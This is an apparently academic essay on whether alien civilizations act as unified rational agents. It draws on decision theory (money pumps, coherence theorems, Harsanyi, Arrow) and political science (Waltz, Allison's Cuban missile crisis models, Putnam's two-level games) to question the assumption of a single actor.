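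Agents that are consistent but narrow are even easier to find. The crater-mapping robot meets decision theory's standards, but it could not function in a kitchen. A decision theorist would readily call it a rational agent, but Lane would not.

Some theorists think that a capable agent would come under pressure to remove its inconsistencies, but this does not follow from the definition of higher-order cognition and needs a separate argument. If an observer knew only that a civilization could cope with almost any situation, the observer would not know whether its choices fit a utility function, and so could not predict those choices by working out what would maximize one.

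## The case for treating a rational agent as one actor

Broad intelligence does not guarantee that a person has consistent preferences, let alone that a civilization has a single set of goals. Lane assumes this unity because a theory seems to need it, but philosophers and economists have other reasons to expect it. Some argue that nothing can act until it settles its inner conflicts, some that a divided agent wastes its resources, and some that a group whose members bargain efficiently will behave like one agent.

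### What a theory needs

A simple calculation illustrates Lane's worry about "speculative freedom". Suppose a theorist can think of ten possible goals for a civilization. If the civilization is one actor, there are ten possibilities. If it has three factions, each with any of the ten goals, and there are four ways they might settle disputes, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 possibilities, even before the theorist considers how powerful each faction is.

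The political scientist Kenneth Waltz based his theory of international politics on a similar assumption. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) describes the states in his theory as unitary actors with a single motive, the wish to survive. The theory is meant to explain why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. For example, a democracy and a monarchy that face the same powerful neighbour may both arm themselves or look for allies.

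Waltz compares this with the economics of competitive markets. If many firms sell the same thing, each has to behave as the market requires or go out of business, so an economist can predict what firms will do without studying how any of them is organized. But if only a few large firms share a market, each has some choice in how it behaves, and economists can say useful things about them but "nothing for sure". Waltz thinks states are more like these few large firms. His theory can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressure outweighs the state's internal disposition, which he says seldom happens.

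John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist, finds a further problem with Waltz's theory in *Reckless States and Realism*. Waltz also accepts that states often behave foolishly, which would make the world more competitive than it is in his theory. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked.

Waltz defends the assumption on the grounds that a theory has to leave most things out. To explain a particular decision, he will consider a state's internal politics, but he counts that as analysis rather than theory. This division is reasonable, and it would also let Lane start with a unified civilization and add complications later, but it does not make the assumption of unity any more likely to be true.

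A common reply is that we should judge a model by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. That works for Waltz, because historians can compare his theory with centuries of wars and alliances, but Lane has no such record. He also overstates the need to assume a single actor, since economists and political scientists have built useful theories of families, legislatures and other divided groups. Those theories need information about a group's members that nobody has for extraterrestrials, but this lack of information is a reason to be less confident in any prediction.

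Competition lets economists ignore the inside of a firm, so it matters whether anything similar happens between civilizations. Lane discusses the "dark forest" hypothesis, taken from the novelist Liu Cixin, that every civilization is a deadly threat to every other and the safest policy is to hide and to strike first. If that were true, one faction that broadcast its location could get everyone around it killed. Civilizations that couldn't restrain their factions would tend to disappear, and the survivors would be fairly unified, at least about staying silent.

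But Lane doubts that any ancient civilization has fully followed this strategy. Such a civilization would have sent probes to destroy young societies before they became dangerous, and Earth, which has never hidden, still exists. If such attacks are rare, they can't have removed many of the divided civilizations. A civilization that has never met another is under less outside pressure than any state on Earth, and by Waltz's reasoning that is when internal differences matter most.

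### One body, one action

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989) argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that people have to regard themselves as one agent because they have to act and each has only one body to act with. This reason for unity comes from the needs of agents rather than those of theorists. Korsgaard was answering Derek Parfit, who thought that a person's existence amounts to no more than the existence of a brain and body and a series of related physical and mental events. She supposes for the sake of argument that no deeper fact unites a person.

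Korsgaard's main example is people with split brains, in whom surgeons have cut the nerves connecting the two hemispheres. In some experiments the hemispheres seem unaware of each other's activities. Korsgaard asks us to imagine that they disagree about what to do and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body would try to do different things, and neither hemisphere would get what it wanted, so they have to agree somehow. In everyday life, people with split brains do appear unified, apparently because their hemispheres find other ways to communicate. If the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right one feels the tug and looks too.

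Korsgaard adds that people who deliberate choose among their desires by a principle they regard as their own, rather than just waiting to see which desire is strongest. Choosing in this way unifies the person.

She applies the same reasoning to groups. A nation, as she uses the word, is a set of people with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions together, and give certain people or bodies the authority to speak for all of them. This doesn't require an extra entity above the citizens. There are therefore "agents of different sizes in the world", and a civilization could be a very large one.

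Whether the argument applies to a civilization depends on how much its parts have to share. Korsgaard says that people who share a territory have a pressing need to form a state, and that the parts of one body have an even more pressing need to form a person. Unlike two people, one body can't walk north and south at the same time. A civilization with billions of bodies could use some of them to broadcast while the rest kept quiet.

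The parts would be in a similar position to the two hemispheres if they all depended on something they could use for only one purpose at a time, such as a single fleet. Lane's own scenario suggests they would not. He imagines probes that copy themselves from materials they find, so that a handful of launches produces hundreds of thousands of probes and uses few of the home planet's resources. If exploring the galaxy takes so few resources, a small faction might be able to run its own programme without asking anyone. The probes would be even harder to control. Unless someone finds a way around the speed of light, the reply to a question sent to a probe 1,000 light years away will take 2,000 years to arrive, and hemispheres with comparable delays could not coordinate the movements needed for walking.

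A defender of the argument can reply that many bodies may still share one fate. If a broadcast could bring an attack on everybody, everybody has a strong reason to set up an authority to control broadcasting. This shows that the civilization needs unity, but not that it has achieved it. People who share a territory often urgently need a common government but fight a civil war instead of forming one.

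Even a single body needs less unity than the argument may suggest. If two captains take turns steering a ship toward different ports, the ship has one heading at any moment, so its crew has settled the conflict as far as action requires. But an observer could not explain the whole voyage by one destination. Korsgaard answers that most of the things people care about, such as careers and friendships, take time, so a person has to cooperate with the later occupants of the same body. She even says that you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead.

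In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Jonny Anomaly (2008) objects that the need to carry out projects does not bind together a whole life, since a rewarding project can take a few weeks and a meaningful friendship can last a few months. If a body had a series of occupants, the earlier ones couldn't help the later ones in exchange for a present benefit, because that benefit would have to travel back in time. Korsgaard partly anticipates this by denying that there is a purely present self with separate interests, since any plan already takes the planner some way into the future. Anomaly accepts this, but "some way" may be much less than a lifetime. A civilization that lasts a million years could therefore be a very long series of agents with different goals.

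Korsgaard's argument is also difficult to use for prediction. She follows Immanuel Kant in distinguishing two ways to regard an agent: from outside, as something to explain and predict, and from inside, as someone who has to decide what to do. Her argument belongs to the inside view, because it gives a deliberating being a reason to treat itself as one agent. An astronomer who wants to predict that being's behaviour also has to assume that beings which need unity usually achieve it. That assumption is safe for animals, since an animal whose halves fought each other would soon starve. It would also be fairly safe for a civilization that was a single long-lived individual with one body, as Lane thinks possible, but much less safe for a civilization of many bodies.

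### Paying to go in circles

Decision theorists argue that an agent whose preferences conflict will lose resources for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up one unit of its resources for any swap that gives it something it prefers. If it starts with A and is offered C, then B, then A, it will accept each swap and end up with A again and three fewer units.

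1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one unit. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and one unit. The agent prefers B to C, so it accepts.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and one unit. The agent prefers A to B, so it accepts.

The agent has A again and is three units poorer. The trader can start over, and after 100 rounds the agent will have lost 300 units. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

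The argument also applies to groups, because majority voting can produce circular preferences even when no voter has them. A group can also lose money this way without any trader. Suppose one government of a planet pays to build a transmitter and the next, which fears attention, pays to take it down. Each change pleases the people in power, but the planet ends up with no transmitter after paying for both projects.

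A clever agent could notice what was happening and refuse the third swap, but it would avoid the loss only by no longer acting on its preference for A over B. A more serious objection is that the pump works only if someone, or some repeating situation, keeps offering the swaps. Tversky's subjects probably came to little harm from their circular preferences, because hardly anyone offers that series of trades. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect fewer circular preferences where they cause larger losses, but very little reason to expect none.

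The argument also only partly establishes that a rational agent is a unified actor. A utility function ranks every pair of options, and so far nothing shows that an agent that can't rank some pairs would lose anything.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents for AI safety, uses this gap in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines a two-member committee that shares a pizza and changes the order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will accept either topping on a plain cheese pizza, but they won't exchange pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. They will always accept a pizza with both.

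The committee's preferences have a gap between pepperoni and mushroom. If it were indifferent, it would switch for a small bonus, such as an extra olive, but it would refuse because one member would lose a favourite topping. A utility function can't represent this gap, because if the two toppings had the same utility, the olive would be enough to make the committee switch.

Yet nobody can pump money out of the committee. Any member will veto a swap that would leave them worse off, counting the price. So no series of approved swaps can end with the original pizza and less money, because at least one member would be worse off than at the start and would have vetoed one of the steps.

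Wentworth adds that the result generalizes beyond the pizza example. If there are finitely many options and an agent's preferences among them contain no circles, some committee with vetoes has exactly the same preferences. So knowing that an agent can't be money-pumped isn't enough to determine whether it has one goal or several.

His main real-world example is a financial market. Markets are about as hard to exploit as anything people have built, but economists know that a market does not in general have a utility function. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on their earlier trades. The same prices can therefore lead to different behaviour on two occasions.

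This answer to the money pump still requires a good deal of coordination, because the veto has to work. If each member could phone the restaurant alone, they might take turns paying to change the order, and the committee would lose money as the planet with the transmitter did. The threat of loss gives factions a reason to stop undoing each other's work, but this is a weaker kind of unity than having the same goals.

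### The gains that a veto gives up

Wentworth later decided that he had been wrong about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes usually have something to gain by giving some of them up. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
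| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David have a pizza, and from time to time someone offers to replace it with another, chosen at random. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Before the offers begin, David and John can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Suppose the contract lowers the chance of mushroom from 40% to 30%, raises the chance of pepperoni from 20% to 30%, and leaves anchovy at 40%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 1.8 to 1.9. They can keep signing such contracts until no further contract would make both better off. At that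 point, they choose as a single agent with a utility function would.

This is a better argument for unity than the money pump, because it explains how a divided agent could become a unified one and why its members would want it to. Wentworth and Lorell call their presentation informal and point out several problems. The members have to agree on which offers are likely, or there might be no contract that both find attractive, though bets or insurance might help. In the simplest version, the members also plan ahead when they sign the contract but never when they accept or refuse a pizza.

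Most economists think real markets do not behave like one big agent. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But those contracts might cost more to write and enforce than they would bring in. Enforcement would be especially hard for a civilization. A faction that gives up a veto today needs to know that its rivals will keep their side of the bargain in a thousand years, when they may be much stronger. An authority that could guarantee this would already have largely unified the civilization.

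*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* separates two standards of efficiency. An agent meets the weaker one if no one can trade with it in a way that guarantees it loses money, and the stronger one if it never passes up a guaranteed gain. The character J expects many real systems to meet the weaker standard but far fewer to meet the stronger, and concludes that groups of agents do not in general act like a single agent. N expects sufficiently competent traders to find the gains. They disagree mostly about how competent the members are and how easily they can make deals, so the answer could differ between a stock exchange, a parliament and a civilization.

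### Whether coherence requires a utility function

Some writers on AI make the stronger claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent which does not maximize expected utility will do worse, by its own standards, than it could have. If that were true, a sufficiently capable agent would have to be a single maximizer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists.

The result that people have most often in mind is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that an observer can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

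- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both gambles, and likewise for any other percentage.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

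The theorem is not about losses. Other results are, but Thornley points out that they don't fill the gap. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but they don't limit what the agent wants. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding bad strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

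Much therefore depends on whether gaps in an agent's preferences can make it lose. Suppose a state can't rank a port it owns against a certain island, and it trades the port for the island. Later the port loses a dock. The state can't rank the island against the smaller port either, and it trades back. In neither trade did it choose something it liked less than what it had, but it ends up with a worse port than it started with.

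Thornley answers that the state can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. Having given up the intact port, it will refuse the damaged one and keep the island. This doesn't violate any of its preferences, since it never preferred the damaged port to the island. If the port had gained a dock in the meantime, the state could accept it. Wentworth's original committee would have missed this improvement, because one member would have vetoed the first trade.

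Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends money-pump arguments, replies that the policy makes no sense when the state has to apply it. In his view, whether a choice is reasonable depends only on what can still happen. The state can no longer keep the intact port, so the fact that it once could have is no reason to refuse the damaged one.

This may be right about what rationality requires. But the claim about capable agents is a prediction, and a capable agent could adopt Thornley's policy because it prevents losses, even if philosophers reject that reason. The possibility that such an agent could exist and do well matters for predicting an unknown civilization.

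Another reply to Thornley is that he asks too much of the word "theorem". One can prove, for example, that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every possible exchange and can't be money-pumped. Thornley accepts this proof. But the proof assumes completeness, since an agent that can price every exchange has no gaps in its preferences. Ruling out circular preferences also isn't enough to show that the agent maximizes expected utility.

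In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues, against Rohin Shah and others, that coherence arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed. She claims that there is a pressure in that direction, which is more plausible than claiming that a proof rules out every other kind of agent. But a stronger pressure can outweigh it. For example, a faction that expects little influence over the unified civilization has a reason to resist unification, even if the civilization as a whole would gain, unless the others can find a way to compensate it.

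### Adding up the members' goals

If the factions did come to act as one maximizer, what would it maximize? In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that gives an answer. It has three conditions:

1. Each member's preferences among gambles meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
2. The group's preferences meet them too.
3. Whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

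Everyone uses the same probabilities. It follows that the group acts as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here uᵢ is the utility of member i, aᵢ is that member's weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. If the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the other, then all the weights are positive, though the theorem doesn't determine how large they are.

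As an example, take one of Lane's Defenders and one of his Explorers, with utilities chosen for illustration:

| Policy | Defender | Explorer | Group, equal weights | Group, 0.8 for the Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and do nothing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Send covert probes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Broadcast | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the group sends covert probes, which is neither member's favourite. If the Defender's weight is 0.8 and the Explorer's is 0.2, the group hides. In both cases an outsider could predict the group's choices from one set of goals, although the members still disagree.

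Harsanyi's result depends heavily on the third condition. Suppose one coin toss decides whether both members get what they most want or neither does, and another decides which of the two gets it. Each member has a 50% chance either way, so each is indifferent, and the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. A group that disliked unequal results for their own sake would violate this condition, and Harsanyi's formula would not describe it.

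Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. If a group has one prize and two equally deserving members, it may well prefer tossing a coin to giving the prize directly to either of them. A maximizer of expected utility can't have this preference, because it never values a coin toss above the better of the two results. One can reply that a prize won in a fair draw is a different outcome from the same prize given as a favour, and that members may care about the difference. But if an outcome's description can include anything about how the group reached it, it becomes harder to find behaviour that the theory excludes.

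In the dispute over unity, the second condition is a bigger problem because it assumes that the group already has the preferences of a single rational agent. Harsanyi's theorem describes what a unified group that respects its members would want, but it gives no reason to think a group will be unified.

A related result doesn't need that assumption. Suppose the members share the same beliefs, choose one plan for the whole future, and may use lotteries to choose among plans. Suppose also that no other plan would be better for one member without being worse for another. The plan they choose then maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so they will act as one agent even if they only meant to look after themselves. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts are one way to reach such a plan, and all the difficulties of making and enforcing contracts apply here too.

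### When the members disagree about the facts

So far the members have differed in what they want but agreed about what is likely. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the result no longer holds when they differ in both.

Suppose the civilization has discovered some strangers and must decide whether to contact them. The Defender thinks the chance that they are hostile is 80%, and the Explorer thinks it is 20%. If the strangers turn out to be hostile, the Defender's faction will take over the government, and if friendly, the Explorer's will. Staying silent is worth 0 to both.

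| | Defender | Explorer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, strangers hostile | 9 | −11 | −2 |
| Contact, strangers friendly | −11 | 9 | −2 |

The Defender expects 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5 from contact. The Explorer, who thinks the strangers are probably friendly, also expects 5, so both want to make contact. But a group that gives them equal weight gets −2 from contact whether the strangers are hostile or friendly, so whatever it believes about them, it will choose silence against the wishes of every member.

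Other weights and beliefs would let the group agree with its members in this case, but Mongin's result covers all the choices a group might face. He assumes that the members and the group each maximize expected utility using their own probabilities, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Apart from some special cases, the group's beliefs and goals must then be those of one member, who is in effect a dictator. If the group must also side with a member whenever the others are indifferent, even a dictatorship cannot meet the conditions.

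The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler replied in 2004 that a group need not respect this kind of agreement. The Defender and the Explorer want the same action only because each thinks the other is mistaken, just as two duellists agree to fight because each expects to win. If the group has to follow its members' shared preference only when they also agree about the relevant probabilities, it can average both their utilities and their beliefs without contradiction. That may be good advice for a government, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because someone would have to stop the two factions from doing what both want.

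Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, found in 2017 that if members with different beliefs make an efficient agreement, it gives more weight over time to those whose predictions come true. If the Defender and the Explorer start with equal weights and the strangers prove hostile, the Defender will have 80% of the weight from then on. Both would accept this in advance because each expects to be right. The group would still follow a single plan, but an outsider who hadn't seen the agreement would think its goals changed with events.

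Differences in belief might matter less in an advanced civilization whose members shared all their evidence, since they would probably come to agree on many subjects. But Lane's argument requires a civilization to be unified in its dealings with outsiders, and before it has met any, its members have very little evidence about whether outsiders are dangerous. Their beliefs would depend mostly on their starting assumptions and could remain very different for a long time.

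## The case that internal politics changes what an agent does

The arguments for unity rest mostly on what the parts of an agent would gain by acting together. Political scientists have studied many states whose parts had much to gain from acting together but failed to do so. More surprisingly, the mathematics of voting shows that a group of perfectly consistent members can follow a fair procedure and still contradict itself.

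### A civilization as a set of institutions

In the abstract of *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics*, Lindsey argues that whether a civilization would spend resources looking for others, whom it would want to contact, and why are all political questions. On Earth, legislatures, universities and rich donors decide whether anyone builds a radio telescope, and they want different things from it. If another civilization developed similarly, whoever answered our signal would probably represent one of its political or social institutions. Another institution might send a different answer, or object to sending any.

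Lindsey therefore treats Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of others, as a problem of collective action. Such problems arise when a group would gain from something that no member has enough reason to provide. Suppose ten states share a planet, and a beacon would take 30 units of resources to build and be worth 10 units to each state. A unified civilization would build it, because the total benefit would be 100 units. No single state would use 30 units to gain 10, and each would prefer that the other nine provided the resources, so the planet may stay silent although everyone on it would like a beacon.

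Division has the opposite effect if broadcasting takes few resources. Suppose 1,000 institutions each own a strong enough transmitter, and each independently has a 1% chance of using it in a given century. The chance that nobody uses one is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. So a divided civilization is less likely than a unified one to carry out joint projects that take many resources, but more likely to do things that take few resources and that most of its members oppose.

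Lindsey adds that his approach eases some of the fear that contact would be disastrous for the less developed side. One possible reason is that a divided civilization may contain opponents of conquest. But it may also contain a faction that would attack against the wishes of the rest, so this reassurance seems weak.

The argument depends on the other civilization having developed somewhat as ours did, and Lane could object that this is the mirror-image fallacy again. But his own paper weakens that objection. Lane argues that diverse cultures would probably evolve on any planet the size of Earth, that trade and war would bring them into contact, and that such contact seems essential to the birth of a technological civilization. If so, technological civilizations start out divided, and any later unification would need to be explained.

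Other writers on SETI have raised similar doubts. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) considered possible differences within an extraterrestrial population. Centauri Dreams' *What Can SETI Scholars Learn from the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (2020) urged researchers to stop tacitly assuming a unified civilization, on our world or any other. *SETI in 2022* (Wright, Huston and colleagues, 2024), a review of that year's research, notes that political scientists had criticized the assumption of a unified rational actor before Lindsey applied the criticism to extraterrestrials.

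### One blockade, three explanations

The best-known version of that criticism is Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), which explains the same events in three different ways. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers considered doing nothing, negotiating, bombing the sites or invading the island. Within a week they settled on a naval blockade.

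Allison's first model treats the United States as one person who compares the options and picks the best one. On this account, the government chose a blockade because the alternatives were worse. Doing nothing would have made American warnings worthless, and bombing the missile sites would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have started a war. A blockade showed resolve and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in waters where the American navy was much stronger.

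The second model treats the government as a collection of large organizations that mostly follow their own routines. Leaders depend on these organizations for information and can choose only among the options the organizations prepare. Ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force each wanted to fly the plane. Some advisers hoped for a small strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force instead offered a much larger attack, based on its existing plans, and would not promise to destroy every missile. The blockade looked better partly because the small strike was not available.

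In the third model, the decision results from bargaining among officials whose views depend partly on the offices they hold. The military chiefs wanted to attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, at first doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. But Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviets against such weapons a month earlier, and congressional elections were a few weeks away, so he could hardly do nothing. His brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. The blockade won because the advisers closest to the president came to support it.

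Allison thought the models complemented each other, and a defender of the single-actor model can accommodate some of the second model by saying that a rational state chooses the best option it has, given what it knows. But the single-actor model fits too many outcomes. If Kennedy had bombed the sites, the model could have explained that too, as a rational attempt to remove the missiles before they were ready. To predict the blockade, an observer would have needed to know what the Air Force was offering and whom the president trusted.

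The political scientist Stephen Krasner replied in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison understated the president's power. A president appoints most of his advisers and decides whose advice to take, so the bargaining happens largely on his terms. This is a fair point about Kennedy, who chose the members of the group that debated the crisis. It suggests that a state is more unified when one person can overrule everyone else, but a civilization may not have such a person.

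### Deals that a government can get approved

The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Only a few of his advisers knew of the promise, since the public and the allies might have rejected an open trade. A deal that suits two leaders can therefore still fail because their publics or allies oppose it.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes a negotiator as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who have to approve the result. The deals those people would approve form the negotiator's *win-set*. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

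Suppose states A and B are dividing 100 units of income from a gas field on their border. A's government would accept any share of at least 30, and B's government would let A have up to 70. If the governments could decide alone, any share for A between 30 and 70 would do. But A's parliament has 100 members, and they differ in the smallest share they will accept:

| Smallest acceptable share for A | Members | Members in favour at that share |
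|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 20 | 40 |
| 45 | 15 | 55 |
| 60 | 15 | 70 |
| 75 | 30 | 100 |

If approval takes a simple majority, A needs a share of at least 45, and the possible deals shrink to those between 45 and 70. If it takes two-thirds, A needs at least 60, and only deals between 60 and 70 are left. The stricter voting rule raises A's minimum from 45 to 60 even though nobody in A has changed their mind about gas.

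The narrower range can help A. If the two sides usually meet in the middle of the range, A gets 50 when its government decides alone, 57.5 when its parliament must approve the deal by a simple majority, and 65 when approval takes two-thirds. A's negotiators can truthfully say that their parliament would reject offers below the range. But if B's parliament refuses to give A more than 55, only deals between 45 and 55 are possible under A's simple-majority rule, and none are possible under the two-thirds rule, even though both governments would have accepted an even split.

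Putnam distinguishes a state that breaks its word deliberately from one whose leader cannot deliver what he agreed to. President Woodrow Wilson helped write the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. In the Senate's final vote in 1920, 49 senators supported a version with reservations and 35 opposed it, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. Foreign governments that had treated Wilson's wishes as those of the United States were wrong about whether the country would join the League of Nations.

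One could still describe A as a single actor that will not accept less than 60. That description would predict well until A changed its voting rule or held an election. It would then fail, and no one could have foreseen this from A's earlier behaviour alone.

### Majorities that run in a circle

A's parliament has a definite minimum, but some groups have no stable preference at all. Lane's Explorers and Defenders agree on what matters most, but suppose they disagreed and there were a third faction, the Strikers. All three factions are equally large, and they have found a planet with a young civilization on it.

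| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | Contact | Hide | Attack |
| Defenders | Hide | Attack | Contact |
| Strikers | Attack | Contact | Hide |

Each ranking makes sense by itself. The Explorers want to talk and would rather hide than kill. The Defenders want to keep their location secret, and if they can't hide, they would rather strike first than reveal it by talking. The Strikers expect the strangers to find them eventually, so they want to remove the threat or, failing that, learn about it. They consider hiding the worst choice because the threat would keep growing.

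Explorers and Strikers prefer contact to hiding, Explorers and Defenders prefer hiding to attack, and Defenders and Strikers prefer attack to contact. Each of these preferences wins a vote by two to one, so the civilization has circular preferences even though no faction does. It could therefore be money-pumped, paying repeatedly to switch from one policy to another.

Suppose the civilization votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third:

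| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact or hide | Contact | Contact or attack | Attack |
| Hide or attack | Hide | Hide or contact | Contact |
| Attack or contact | Attack | Attack or hide | Hide |

The option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the voting order decides whether the young civilization gets a greeting or a missile. An outside observer who knew everything the factions wanted still could not predict the policy without knowing the voting order.

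The order of voting still decides the result when factions vote strategically. In the first order, the Explorers can see that contact will lose to attack in the second round, and attack is the result they like least. If they vote for hiding in the first round instead, hiding goes on to beat attack. When every faction looks ahead in this way, the second order produces an attack and the third produces contact.

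The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and people have argued ever since about how common they are. If each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. Real opinions are not random, and cycles can be prevented altogether if voters agree on what the choice is about. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters will not produce a cycle if the options lie on a line, such as from cautious to bold, and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from his favourite. If the Defenders in the example disliked attack more than contact, contact would beat both alternatives and the order of voting would not matter.

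In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the well-known historical examples of cycles and concluded that nearly all of them rested on mistakes about what the voters wanted. That is good evidence that cycles seldom determine what human legislatures do. It is weaker evidence about a civilization facing strangers for the first time, because its factions would have had little chance to develop a shared sense of which policies are similar.

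### What Arrow's theorem adds

An obvious response is to replace majority voting with something better. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, revised 1963) how little this can achieve. Suppose a group has at least two members and at least three options, and wants a rule that turns its members' rankings into a consistent ranking of all the options. Arrow asked for four things:

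- The rule should work whatever consistent rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group should too.
- The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how the members rank those two.
- No member should be a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite group can meet all four requirements and always give a consistent ranking. Majority voting meets the four but is not always consistent. Other rules are consistent but give up one of the four. For example, the members could give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Suppose three members rank contact first, hiding second and attack last, while two rank hiding first, attack second and contact last. Hiding gets 7 points, contact 6 and attack 2, so the group hides. Attack was nobody's first choice, but if someone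 takes it off the list and the members score the remaining two options one and zero, contact wins by 3 points to 2 and the group's policy changes.

Arrow's result is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem, in which a group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities and so never has cyclic preferences. Arrow's rules use only the members' rankings, whereas Harsanyi's sum also depends on how strongly each member feels and how much weight each one gets. A group that has agreed on those weights can escape Arrow's result. But rival factions fight over the weights, and each has a reason to exaggerate how strongly it feels.

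A group can also leave some options unranked, like Wentworth's pizza committee, whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, or it can accept a dictator. Arrow's theorem therefore allows a group to behave consistently, but only if it gives something up, and an outsider cannot assume that an unknown civilization has done so.

### Agreeing with the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Beliefs can go wrong in the same way as preferences. Suppose a civilization detects a fleet near its borders, and three of its agencies vote on whether the strangers can attack and whether they intend to. The strangers are a threat only if both are true.

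| | They can attack | They intend to | They are a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observatory | Yes | No | No |
| Embassy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency is consistent, but one majority holds that the strangers can attack, another holds that they intend to, and a third denies that they are a threat. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in the 1980s in courts with several judges, where a majority can accept each element of a claim while a different majority rejects the claim.

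In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) proved that the problem is general for groups that judge several connected statements, such as two claims and their combination. No method can guarantee complete and consistent judgments if it treats all members equally and settles every statement by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that statement. Groups can repair an inconsistency, for instance by voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows, but they may then adopt a conclusion that most members reject.

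The repair that a group chooses can determine whether it goes to war. If this civilization votes on the reasons, it will conclude that the strangers are a threat and may attack them, but if it votes directly on whether they are a threat, it will leave them alone. If it leaves the inconsistency unrepaired, the treasury might pay for new defences because the majority thinks the strangers can attack, while the fleet goes home because the majority thinks there is no threat. No single set of beliefs would then explain the civilization's behaviour.

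### How humanity might treat a signal

Humanity, the only technological civilization we can study, has not acted as a unit toward possible extraterrestrials. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short message toward a star cluster thousands of light years away. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) reports that later transmissions have been rare and privately funded. Opponents want governments to stop such transmissions. Under a protocol that SETI researchers adopted in 1989, whoever confirms a signal should announce it openly and not reply before international consultations, but the protocol is not binding. Anyone who received the Arecibo message might think that humanity wants contact, although humanity has never decided whether it does.

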